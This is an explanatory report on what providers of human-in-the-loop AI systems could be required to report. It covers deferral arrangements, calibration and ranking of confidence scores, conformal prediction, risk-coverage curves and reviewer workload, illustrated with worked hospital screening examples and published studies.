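# Minimum reporting standards for AI systems under human oversight: what buyers and regulators could require

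## What is a human-in-the-loop AI system, and why is its accuracy figure not enough?

A human-in-the-loop AI system is an AI system together with the people who check, approve, correct or take over its decisions. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and welfare agencies use them to work out how many hours of home care a person should receive. Software agents that ask for permission mid-task are a newer kind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to aviation, where a person has to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's corrections also serve as training data.

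Organisations often buy an AI system, and regulators permit it, on the understanding that someone will catch its mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. How well oversight works depends on the AI's errors, the people's errors, and which cases go to whom. An accuracy figure for the AI covers only part of this.

### Four ways to divide the work

In an advisory arrangement, the AI offers a reading or a score and a person decides. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officers frequently followed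 the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

Under deferral, the AI decides most cases itself and hands the rest to a person. But it can register high uncertainty and still decide a case itself if its designers gave it no mechanism for handing over. For this reason, the EDPS considers it a flawed assumption about oversight that the system will hand over whatever is unusual, an assumption buyers may make.

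In some AI systems, the AI proposes an output and nothing takes effect until a person approves it. In others, the AI acts while a person watches and can step in. The two can look much the same on a reviewer's screen. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens when the person does nothing. It calls the person a "gate" if outputs are blocked until they approve, and a "switch" if outputs take effect unless they veto them within a limited time. The paper reserves "human in the loop" for the gate and calls the switch "human on the loop", though many writers use "human in the loop" for both. When reviewers fall behind, a gate produces a queue that managers will notice, while a switch lets unchecked decisions through.

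One product can pass through several of these arrangements. Utah allows the company Legion to run an AI that renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree in more than 98% of cases. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have been sent, with required agreement above 99%. After that, they review a random sample each month. The software may stay the same throughout, but a mistake that a physician would have stopped during the first stage can reach a patient in the later ones.

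Each arrangement also has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring is quicker but relies on vigilance, which fades.

Breast screening offers some evidence that the arrangement affects results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that programmes in which AI sorted or referred cases called back 11% fewer women on average for further tests. When AI instead read scans independently alongside a radiologist, results ranged from 20% fewer recalls to 90% more, depending partly on how the programme settled disagreements. The programmes used different AI systems and settings, so the arrangement can't explain all of the variation.

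### Confidence, thresholds and errors

Deferral usually relies on a confidence score, which is the system's estimate, often a percentage, of how likely its output is to be right. Someone chooses a threshold, and when the score falls below it, the system defers the case by withholding its answer and leaving the decision to a person. The deferral rate is the share of all cases that the system defers. Coverage is the share it answers itself, so a system that defers 20% of cases has 80% coverage. Selective error is the error rate on only the cases the system answers.

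Some deferrals follow a fixed rule instead of a score. For example, Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

A reader can make two kinds of error, calling a diseased scan healthy (a miss) or calling a healthy scan diseased (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of diseased scans missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy scans flagged as diseased.

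The choice of threshold can change the results a great deal. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an AI that scored each mammogram from 0 to 1. The AI cleared scans below a lower threshold as normal and raised a warning on scans above an upper one, and radiologists read everything in between. With the same algorithm and scans, the share that the AI could correctly clear ranged from 44.5% to 73.8% depending on the thresholds. The share of cancers that the AI and radiologists together found ranged from 86.8% to 93.3%, and the settings that found the most cancers also raised more false alarms.

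### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital network buys an AI to read 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show disease. The AI answers 8,000 scans, 500 of them diseased, and makes 50 misses and 150 false alarms. It defers the other 2,000 to staff. These also include 500 diseased scans and are harder to read. Staff make 150 misses and 150 false alarms on them, while the AI would have made 200 misses and 300 false alarms. On the 8,000 easier scans, staff working alone would have made 75 misses and 225 false alarms. Assume for now that reviewers accept every reading the AI gives.

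| Who reads which scans | Scans | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, only the scans it answers (selective error) | 8,000 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 2.5% |
| AI alone, every scan | 10,000 | 250 | 450 | 700 | 7% |
| Staff alone, every scan | 10,000 | 225 | 375 | 600 | 6% |
| AI and staff combined | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 5% |

All four error rates are correct, so a seller could truthfully advertise "97.5% accurate" and omit the rest. A buyer who knows that the hospital's own staff err on 6% of scans would then wrongly conclude that the AI errs less than half as often as they do. The AI's 2.5% error rate excludes the 2,000 hardest scans, which the staff's 6% includes. On the full set, the AI errs on 7% of scans, more than the staff do.

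A fair comparison uses the same scans for both. On the 8,000 that the AI answers, it makes 200 errors and staff would make 300, so handing it those scans saves 100 errors. On the deferred scans staff make 300 errors against the AI's 500, so it makes sense for people to read them. The network ends up with 500 errors instead of 600, a real improvement of one sixth and much smaller than the advertised figure suggests. (It may have other reasons to buy. Staff now interpret 2,000 scans from scratch instead of 10,000, which could matter more than accuracy to a hospital short of radiologists.)

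Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for deployment, give the general rule. Write *c* for coverage, *a* for the AI's accuracy on the cases it answers, and *h* for the reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive:

combined accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

For the hospital, combined accuracy is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 85% = 95%, so the combined error is 5%. The seller's figure gives only *a*. If staff made 400 errors on the deferred scans instead of 300, *h* would fall to 80% and the combined error would rise to 6%. The AI would then no longer improve on staff alone, but its advertised error would still be 2.5%. This could happen in practice, since *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more when an AI withheld its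 prediction than when they worked without AI.

Other summary figures can overstate a system's performance in the same way. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines "risk reduction" as the fall in automatically accepted errors when a system defers some cases instead of answering them all. The hospital's AI would score 71% on this measure, because accepted errors drop from 700 to 200. But staff make another 300 errors on the deferred scans, so the total drops only to 500, a reduction of 29%.

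### The same gap in real systems

The mammography simulation by Leibig and colleagues is a close real-world counterpart. At two German screening sites whose data was not used in training, the AI alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. The average radiologist did better, with 87.2% and 93.4%, and the two combined did better still, with 89.8% and 94.3%. A buyer who saw only the AI's standalone result would have rejected a system that could help. Seen on their own, the results for cases where the AI was confident would have made it seem better than radiologists in general.

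The results warrant some caution because the simulation assumed, like the hospital example, that radiologists accept every confident reading. It also counted only cancers that screening had detected, so it left out any that both original readers missed. The company Vara funded the study and employed some of its authors.

Later evidence from routine use is encouraging but not decisive. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about level. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out that the larger and more precise gains come from studies that, like PRAIM, did not assign women at random. Differences between the groups at the outset could produce this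 pattern. Ciurescu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of AI working alone varied too widely between studies for an average to predict its accuracy in a new programme, and they advise local testing before deployment.

AI systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, each of which required finding evidence in a patient's record and reaching a verdict. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% accuracy for AI and reviewers together, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Claude Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. On 10,000 cases, that difference would mean about 960 extra reviews. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers would get 90% of these cases right, so the staffing figures hold only for reviewers with about that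 accuracy.

### Who needs which figures

No single organisation has all the figures in the hospital table. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, can work out the selective error and the error of the AI alone, as long as it keeps the answers that the AI withheld. The deployer, here the hospital network, knows how its staff perform. Calculating the combined error requires both sets of figures and the correct answer for each scan, which can take years to establish. Leibig and colleagues counted a mammogram as normal only if the woman was still clear at a follow-up at least 24 months later.

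Before buying, the deployer needs to see the provider's selective error and coverage together, at more than one threshold and for cases like the ones it will handle. The provider needs to hear about mistakes discovered later. Reviewers need a confidence score they can trust on the case in front of them and some knowledge of where the system tends to fail.

The deployer also has to know how well its reviewers perform. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking how many errors they detect and how often they override the system. It also treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of deficient design, and advises against using such a system until the risks are dealt with. That seems too sweeping as a general rule, because the hospital's AI refers one scan in five to a human, and the network still makes fewer errors with it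 than without it.

Regulators need results from actual use, and some already ask for them. Legion must report to Utah's Office of AI Policy every month. For a separate prescription-renewal pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce invited the state's medical board to review how often the AI and physicians agreed and how cases were escalated (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, but a mistake that the AI and the physician share counts as a success.

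The people affected by the decisions usually see none of this. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes public-benefits systems that wrongly cut off support or accused claimants of fraud, and notes that people may not know an algorithm was involved. Michigan incurred $75 million of liability in litigation over its faulty fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance. An average error rate is of limited use to someone contesting a single decision. A patient of the hospital network would first want to know whether her scan was one of the 8,000 on which the AI's reading simply stood.

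## What should be reported about the system's confidence?

An AI that defers cases usually chooses them by its confidence score, so a buyer needs to know how good that score is. A score is calibrated if stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Providers should report both properties, because a score can have either without the other. For example, a system that marks every answer 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help anyone find the wrong answers (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*).

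### Why deferral depends mainly on ranking

Suppose two AIs read the same 1,000 scans and each gets 800 right. AI A reports 80% confidence on every scan, so it is perfectly calibrated. AI B reports 99% confidence on 800 scans and gets 760 of them (95%) right. It reports 90% confidence on the other 200 but gets only 40 of them (20%) right. B is overconfident in both groups, and far more so in the second.

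Suppose the hospital sends 200 scans to its staff. B's 200 lowest-scored scans contain 160 of its 200 errors, which leaves 40 errors among the other 800 scans, a selective error of 5%. A's scores give no reason to pick one scan over another, so the hospital might pick 200 at random. Those would contain about 40 errors, and the selective error would stay at about 20%.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

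AUROC = P(*C*⁺ > *C*⁻) + ½ P(*C*⁺ = *C*⁻)

Here *C*⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and *C*⁻ is the confidence of the wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. A gets 0.5 because every pair ties. For B, the right answer has the higher score in 76% of pairs and ties in 23%, so its AUROC is 0.76 + 0.23/2 = 0.875.

B's provider can easily repair its calibration by checking past results and changing the labels, so that the AI prints 95% where it used to print 99%, and 20% where it used to print 90%. The same 200 scans still go to staff. Relabelling can't improve A, because it can't separate scans that share a score.

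*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports a case of good calibration with mediocre ranking. After recalibration, a small language model's confidence was off by only 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points on average. The model got 49.6% of all questions right. When it answered only the half with the highest combination of three scores, it got 67.4% right. Perfect ranking would have given about 99%.

Ranking also determines how much work people get. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and the share became negligible only at 0.95 or above. In a system with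 deferral, a person has to work through each case where a right answer is withheld. These results come from language models answering without search tools, so an AI that reads scans may do better, but a buyer can't know that unless the provider reports its AUROC.

Calibration still matters for deferral when someone compares the AI with the staff. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ideal rule, which defers a case to a person when that person is more likely than the AI to be right. B reports 90% confidence on its doubtful scans but gets 20% of them right. If staff would get 85% of them right, a hospital that took B's confidence at face value would leave those scans to the less accurate reader.

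### How to measure calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well a system is calibrated. The provider sorts readings into bins by stated confidence and, for each bin, plots the share that turned out right against the average confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

If a bin contains 1,000 readings marked 95% and 850 of them are right, its point on the calibration plot is at 95% on the horizontal axis and 85% on the vertical axis, ten percentage points below the diagonal. A reviewer who trusts the label would expect 50 errors but get 150.

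Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size in 1,000 readings, where the margin of error is about two points either way. But if a bin has only 20 readings and 17 are right, the accuracy is also 85%, and a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly about one time in thirteen. A diagram is therefore hard to interpret unless it shows the number of cases in each bin.

Two common measures reduce calibration to a single number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models' stated confidence, give the formulas for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

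ECE = sum over all bins of (readings in the bin ÷ all readings) × |average confidence − share right|

If the test had 10,000 readings in total, the bin above would add 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 to the ECE. The ECE depends on how the provider sets the bins, so a report should state their number and boundaries.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

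Brier score = (1/*n*) × sum of (*p* − *y*)²

In the example bin, each right reading adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier score's total and each wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.1375. With an accurate label of 85%, the average would be 0.1275. Overconfidence therefore accounts for only 0.01 of the score, and most of the rest comes from the 150 errors. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) points out that the Brier score measures ranking as well as calibration. It is therefore a fair overall measure but a poor way to identify what is wrong.

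The two AIs show why a buyer needs more than one of these figures:

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Selective error after deferring 200 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 | 20% |
| B, original labels | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.875 | 5% |
| B, corrected labels | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 | 5% |

A has a lower, and therefore better, ECE and Brier score than B as originally sold, although B is far more useful for deferral.

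Measures of calibration are missing more often than measures of ranking. A 2015 review by Wessler and colleagues, cited in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), found that 63% of prediction models came with a measure of ranking and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

### What an average hides

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Suppose an AI assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 readings. It labels 800 of them "healthy" and is right on 760 (95%), and it labels 200 "diseased" and is right on 140 (70%). Overall, 900 are right, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated and adds nothing to the ECE. But a doctor who acts on these "diseased" readings will be wrong 30% of the time, instead of the 10% implied by the AI's confidence. Separate figures for each class would reveal this.

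The same can happen between groups of patients. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, confidence must equal the average accuracy. If everyone belongs to one group, an AI can pass by always giving the overall average as its confidence. Finer groups make the test harder to pass. A provider that reports its system as "well calibrated" should name the groups it checked and how many cases each contained.

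Published results show that a system's calibration can vary with the type of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about spatial scenes and about exact words in books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Earlier medical studies, summarised in *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), found that calibration varied between specialties.

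A hospital also needs figures from its own patients, because calibration can change with the share of patients who are ill. For example, at a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have a disease, an AI might flag 450 of them, along with 50 healthy patients. 90% of its flags are right, so a stated confidence of 90% for each flag is accurate. If the same AI is used at a screening site where 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, and its miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, but its stated confidence for each is still 90%.

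### Where the scores come from

An image classifier computes a number for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%. The highest probability is usually the confidence score. This score tends to be too high. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the underlying numbers by a constant that the developer fits on labelled cases kept out of training.

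A developer can estimate a language model's confidence in three main ways. The developer can read the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Token probabilities come straight from the model's computation, but they measure how likely a particular wording is. A model might divide its probability between "pneumonia" and "lung infection" even when both answers refer to the same illness. Tang and Chen tested an alternative by training two versions of a medical model on the same images. One wrote its answer as text, and the other assigned a probability to each permitted answer. Their accuracy was similar on most tasks, though the second version was worse at counting cells. The second version's calibration error was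 up to ten times lower, but it also had an extra component and learned from more labels per image, so the change of format may not explain all of the improvement in calibration.

Asking for a percentage is easier because it works with any commercial model, but the answers are often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. According to the evaluations reviewed in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the wording of the request also matters a great deal, and no single way of asking works best everywhere. Calibration can also deteriorate after reinforcement learning, the reward-based training developers use to improve a model's answers, according to *Position* (2026). An update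 that raises accuracy could therefore make the old confidence figures obsolete.

Some larger models do much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a percentage confidence with every answer. Brier scores, where lower is better, ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models tested, so a buyer can't assume that a newer release has better confidence scores. All of these models have since been overtaken, and the range of scores is more informative than the ranking.

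Agreement between samples requires several runs per question, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. It can also be less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a combined method that took the majority answer and averaged the percentages stated with it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6 points on questions like those used to adjust the model and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these to 9.7 and 18.2, which narrowed the gap from 12.9 points to 8.5.

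A report should name the source of the confidence score, the model version and the exact request, because changing any of them can change the calibration.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some providers instead offer a formal guarantee through conformal prediction, which turns an AI's scores into a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any AI, though a less accurate one will produce longer lists. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) groups it with temperature scaling as a way to impose calibration from outside the model.

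The provider starts with labelled scans that the AI has not trained on. For each scan, it computes how badly the true answer fits the AI's output, for instance as one minus the probability that the AI gave to that answer. With 999 scans and a target of 90%, it sorts these misfit values and uses the 900th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* scans and an allowed failure rate α, the cut-off is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For every new scan, the AI lists each answer whose misfit is at or below the cut-off. The list may contain "healthy", "diseased" or both, and the hospital can send scans with both answers to its staff.

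The guarantee requires that the new scans and the labelled ones be exchangeable, meaning that they could have come from the same pool in any order. It is also an average over all scans. Suppose the hospital reads 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show disease, and the lists contain the right answer for 8,550 of the 9,000 healthy scans (95%) and 450 of the 1,000 diseased ones (45%). The lists are then right for 9,000 of the 10,000 scans, which meets the 90% guarantee even though they omit the right answer for most of the patients who are ill.

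If the hospital starts to receive sicker patients, and 3,000 of 10,000 scans show disease, the same rates give 6,650 + 1,350 = 8,000 correct lists. Coverage in this sense drops to 80%, and the screen shows no warning. A new scanner could have the same effect by making the AI's output match the true answers less well. The hospital would discover the drop only by checking the AI's lists for recent cases against the true answers, and would then need a new cut-off.

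Buyers should also note that the 90% covers all the scans, including those for which the AI lists both answers. A list with both answers is always right, so every failure is a scan with a single answer. If 4,000 of the 10,000 scans got both answers, the 1,000 failures would all be among the other 6,000, and the AI would be wrong on almost 17% of the scans it answered itself. A provider that quotes a conformal guarantee should also report this selective error, the results for each class, and the date and origin of the labelled cases.

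### How often leading models guess

A language model can also withhold an answer by admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures how often models do this on factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

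hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model that never admits ignorance will have a rate near 100%, however much it knows. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

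| Model | Effort setting | Published in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |

Hallucination rates vary very widely among models of broadly similar ability, but the rate leaves out correct answers, which can mislead a buyer. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it must get about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of around 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets fewer than 5% wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, the selective error is about 13%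 for Fable 5.2 and 7% for Carbon, a much smaller difference than that between their hallucination rates. Carbon would also leave roughly four times as many questions for people to look up, about 37% against 9%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the value of the time people would spend looking up answers.

The rate also changes with the setting and the version. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those two figures come from an earlier edition of the test and aren't comparable with current ones, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The benchmark gives buyers a reason to ask for the same rate on the kind of case they handle.

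### Do people use the scores they see?

A sceptic could object that reviewers ignore percentages or misread them, so that better figures would change little. Experiments bear this out in part.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a skewed confidence score. They showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's verdict on which colour had the most, and the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The dot counts were equal, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time, and depending on the group, its scores were accurate, too high, too low, or reversed so that high confidence signalled a mistake.

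People trusted the AI too much at first, and a model of their judgements suggests that they took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. But they learned fast. Between the first ten and last ten of 50 rounds, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one, about as high as with fair scores (86%). With reversed scores, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of that group never learned the pattern.

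So people can compensate for poor calibration, at least if the score ranks well. In this experiment it ranked almost perfectly, so an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. Few real scores rank that well. Participants also learned the right answer at once, whereas the radiologists in the study by Leibig and colleagues would have had to wait two years to learn that some scans were truly normal. A hospital therefore can't count on its staff to work out the correction themselves, and would do better to show them the reliability figures.

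Results on harder tasks are less favourable. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave students visual puzzles and, in a separate experiment, logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. Each group had 20 people.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on logic questions |
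|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Answer with an AI-written explanation | 72.5% |

Showing people the AI's probabilities did not improve accuracy here. One likely reason is that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which made the probabilities of little use. On the visual puzzles, where the probabilities were more spread out, the group that saw them had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, and corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors. The group that saw AI-written explanations had the lowest correction rate, 16.2%. With so few participants, none of these differences between forms of support on the puzzles was statistically significant. Students may also not behave like radiologists.

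Better calibration doesn't reliably help people either. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one user study in which people did better with skewed scores than with accurate ones, and another in which scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. This may be because people know things the AI doesn't. A doctor who has met the patient needs to know how reliable the AI is in the cases where she has doubts, which she can't learn from an average over all patients.

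The objection is therefore a good reason to test an on-screen percentage with the actual reviewers before counting it as a safeguard. It is a weaker reason not to report the figures, since a threshold works whether or not anyone sees the score. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was clearly ahead of the next, and the participant's answer had stood otherwise. The same participants achieved 60.5% when they looked at the same probabilities and decided for themselves.

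## What should be reported about the cases handed to people?

Researchers call deferral by confidence score "selective prediction", an idea that dates from the 1950s. The AI answers a case if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise leaves it to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the AI's share of the work by its coverage (cases answered ÷ all cases) and its selective error (wrong answers ÷ cases answered). Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective error if answers with higher scores are more often correct.

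### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage for every possible threshold. The hospital's AI has a selective error of 7% if it answers all 10,000 scans and 2.5% if it answers 8,000. With a stricter threshold, it answers 6,000 and gets 72 wrong, so its selective error is 1.2%.

Real curves can look much like this. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a classifier that sorted photographs into ten categories and got 6.5% of them wrong. They ranked labelled photographs by confidence and searched for the lowest threshold that kept a cautious upper estimate of the error within a target. With a target of 5%, the classifier classified 96% of new photographs and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it classified 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. The classifier is long out of date, but the method works with any confidence score, as long as later cases come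 from the same population as the labelled ones.

The area under the curve is the average selective error across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Suppose an AI reads ten scans and gets one wrong. The mistake adds 0.01 to the area if it has the lowest confidence and 0.29 if it has the highest, because the most confident answer is counted at every level of coverage and makes up a large share of the answers when coverage is low.

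Traub and colleagues instead divide the AI's unchecked errors by all cases, including the deferred ones. In the ten-scan example, the most confident mistake counts 10 times as much as the least confident one, rather than 29 times. For the hospital, this measure is 7% at full coverage, 2% at 80% and 0.72% at 60%. It shows the share of all patients who receive a wrong answer that nobody checks, but it falls to zero if the AI defers everything.

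Either area can help developers compare methods. A hospital will use only one threshold, or a narrow range of them, so it needs the part of the curve around that threshold or range.

### How a seller can improve the headline

A seller can advertise a lower error rate without improving the AI. Moving the threshold to lower coverage from 80% to 60% cuts the hospital's selective error from 2.5% to 1.2%. Staff then read 4,000 scans instead of 2,000, which takes 333 hours instead of 167 at five minutes a scan.

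The extra work might not help patients. On the additional 2,000 scans, the AI would have made 128 errors (200 minus 72). Suppose staff make 140:

| Coverage | AI errors on answered scans | Selective error | Staff errors on deferred scans | Combined error | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 7% | none | 7% | none |
| 80% | 200 | 2.5% | 300 | 5% | 167 hours |
| 60% | 72 | 1.2% | 440 | 5.1% | 333 hours |

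The advertised error halves, staff time doubles, and 12 more patients get a wrong result. If staff made fewer than 128 errors on the additional scans, the stricter threshold would reduce the combined error, and the hospital would have to decide whether the reduction was worth 167 hours. The selective error alone can't tell a buyer which of these will happen. (An agent that asks for permission before risky steps can improve its record in the same way, by asking more often.)

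### When the system also models the reviewer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how good the reviewer is at a particular kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also estimates how well the person would do. In their example, an AI is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should answer despite its low confidence.

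A standard system is trained to minimise the sum of the AI's errors and a fixed penalty for each deferral. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the person's expected error on the case, and can add a penalty for the person's time. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person is equally reliable on every case.

Suppose the hospital has 200 scans from an old scanner and 200 from a new one, and staff have time to read only 200 of them. On scans from the old scanner, the AI is right 70% of the time and staff 60%. On scans from the new one, the AI is right 90% of the time and staff 98%.

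| Rule | Scans sent to staff | AI errors | Staff errors | Selective error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 80% | Old scanner | 20 | 80 | 10% | 25% |
| Learning to defer | New scanner | 60 | 4 | 30% | 16% |

Learning to defer makes far fewer errors overall with the same staff time, but its selective error is three times as high. A buyer who compared systems only on selective error would choose the one that makes more errors overall.

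This approach needs data on how people decide. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the AI together with a "rejector" that chooses between the AI and the expert, so the system adapts to that expert's strengths. A hospital whose staff have different strengths from that expert may not get the advertised results. The provider should therefore disclose whose decisions it used in training, and the deployer should recheck the rule for handing over cases when its staff changes. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data because real decisions were hard to obtain, so their experiments are better evidence for the principle than for any particular size of benefit.

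### Staff time and queues

Deferred cases can take longer than average, so the deferral rate can understate the work they create. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports reading times from PRAIM, the German screening study. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds to read the others. In the group screened with AI, the 41% of examinations without the tag took about 54% of the reading time. The tag itself may have encouraged radiologists to read faster, so the difference may not be due only to how hard the cases were.

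Staff capacity to review deferred cases matters too. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 scans arrive every month and its staff have 200 hours for deferred ones, enough to read 2,400. They can keep up with a deferral rate of 20%, which gives them 2,000 scans a month. At 40%, they receive 4,000 and leave 1,600 unread each month. After three months, 4,800 scans are waiting, which is two months' work.

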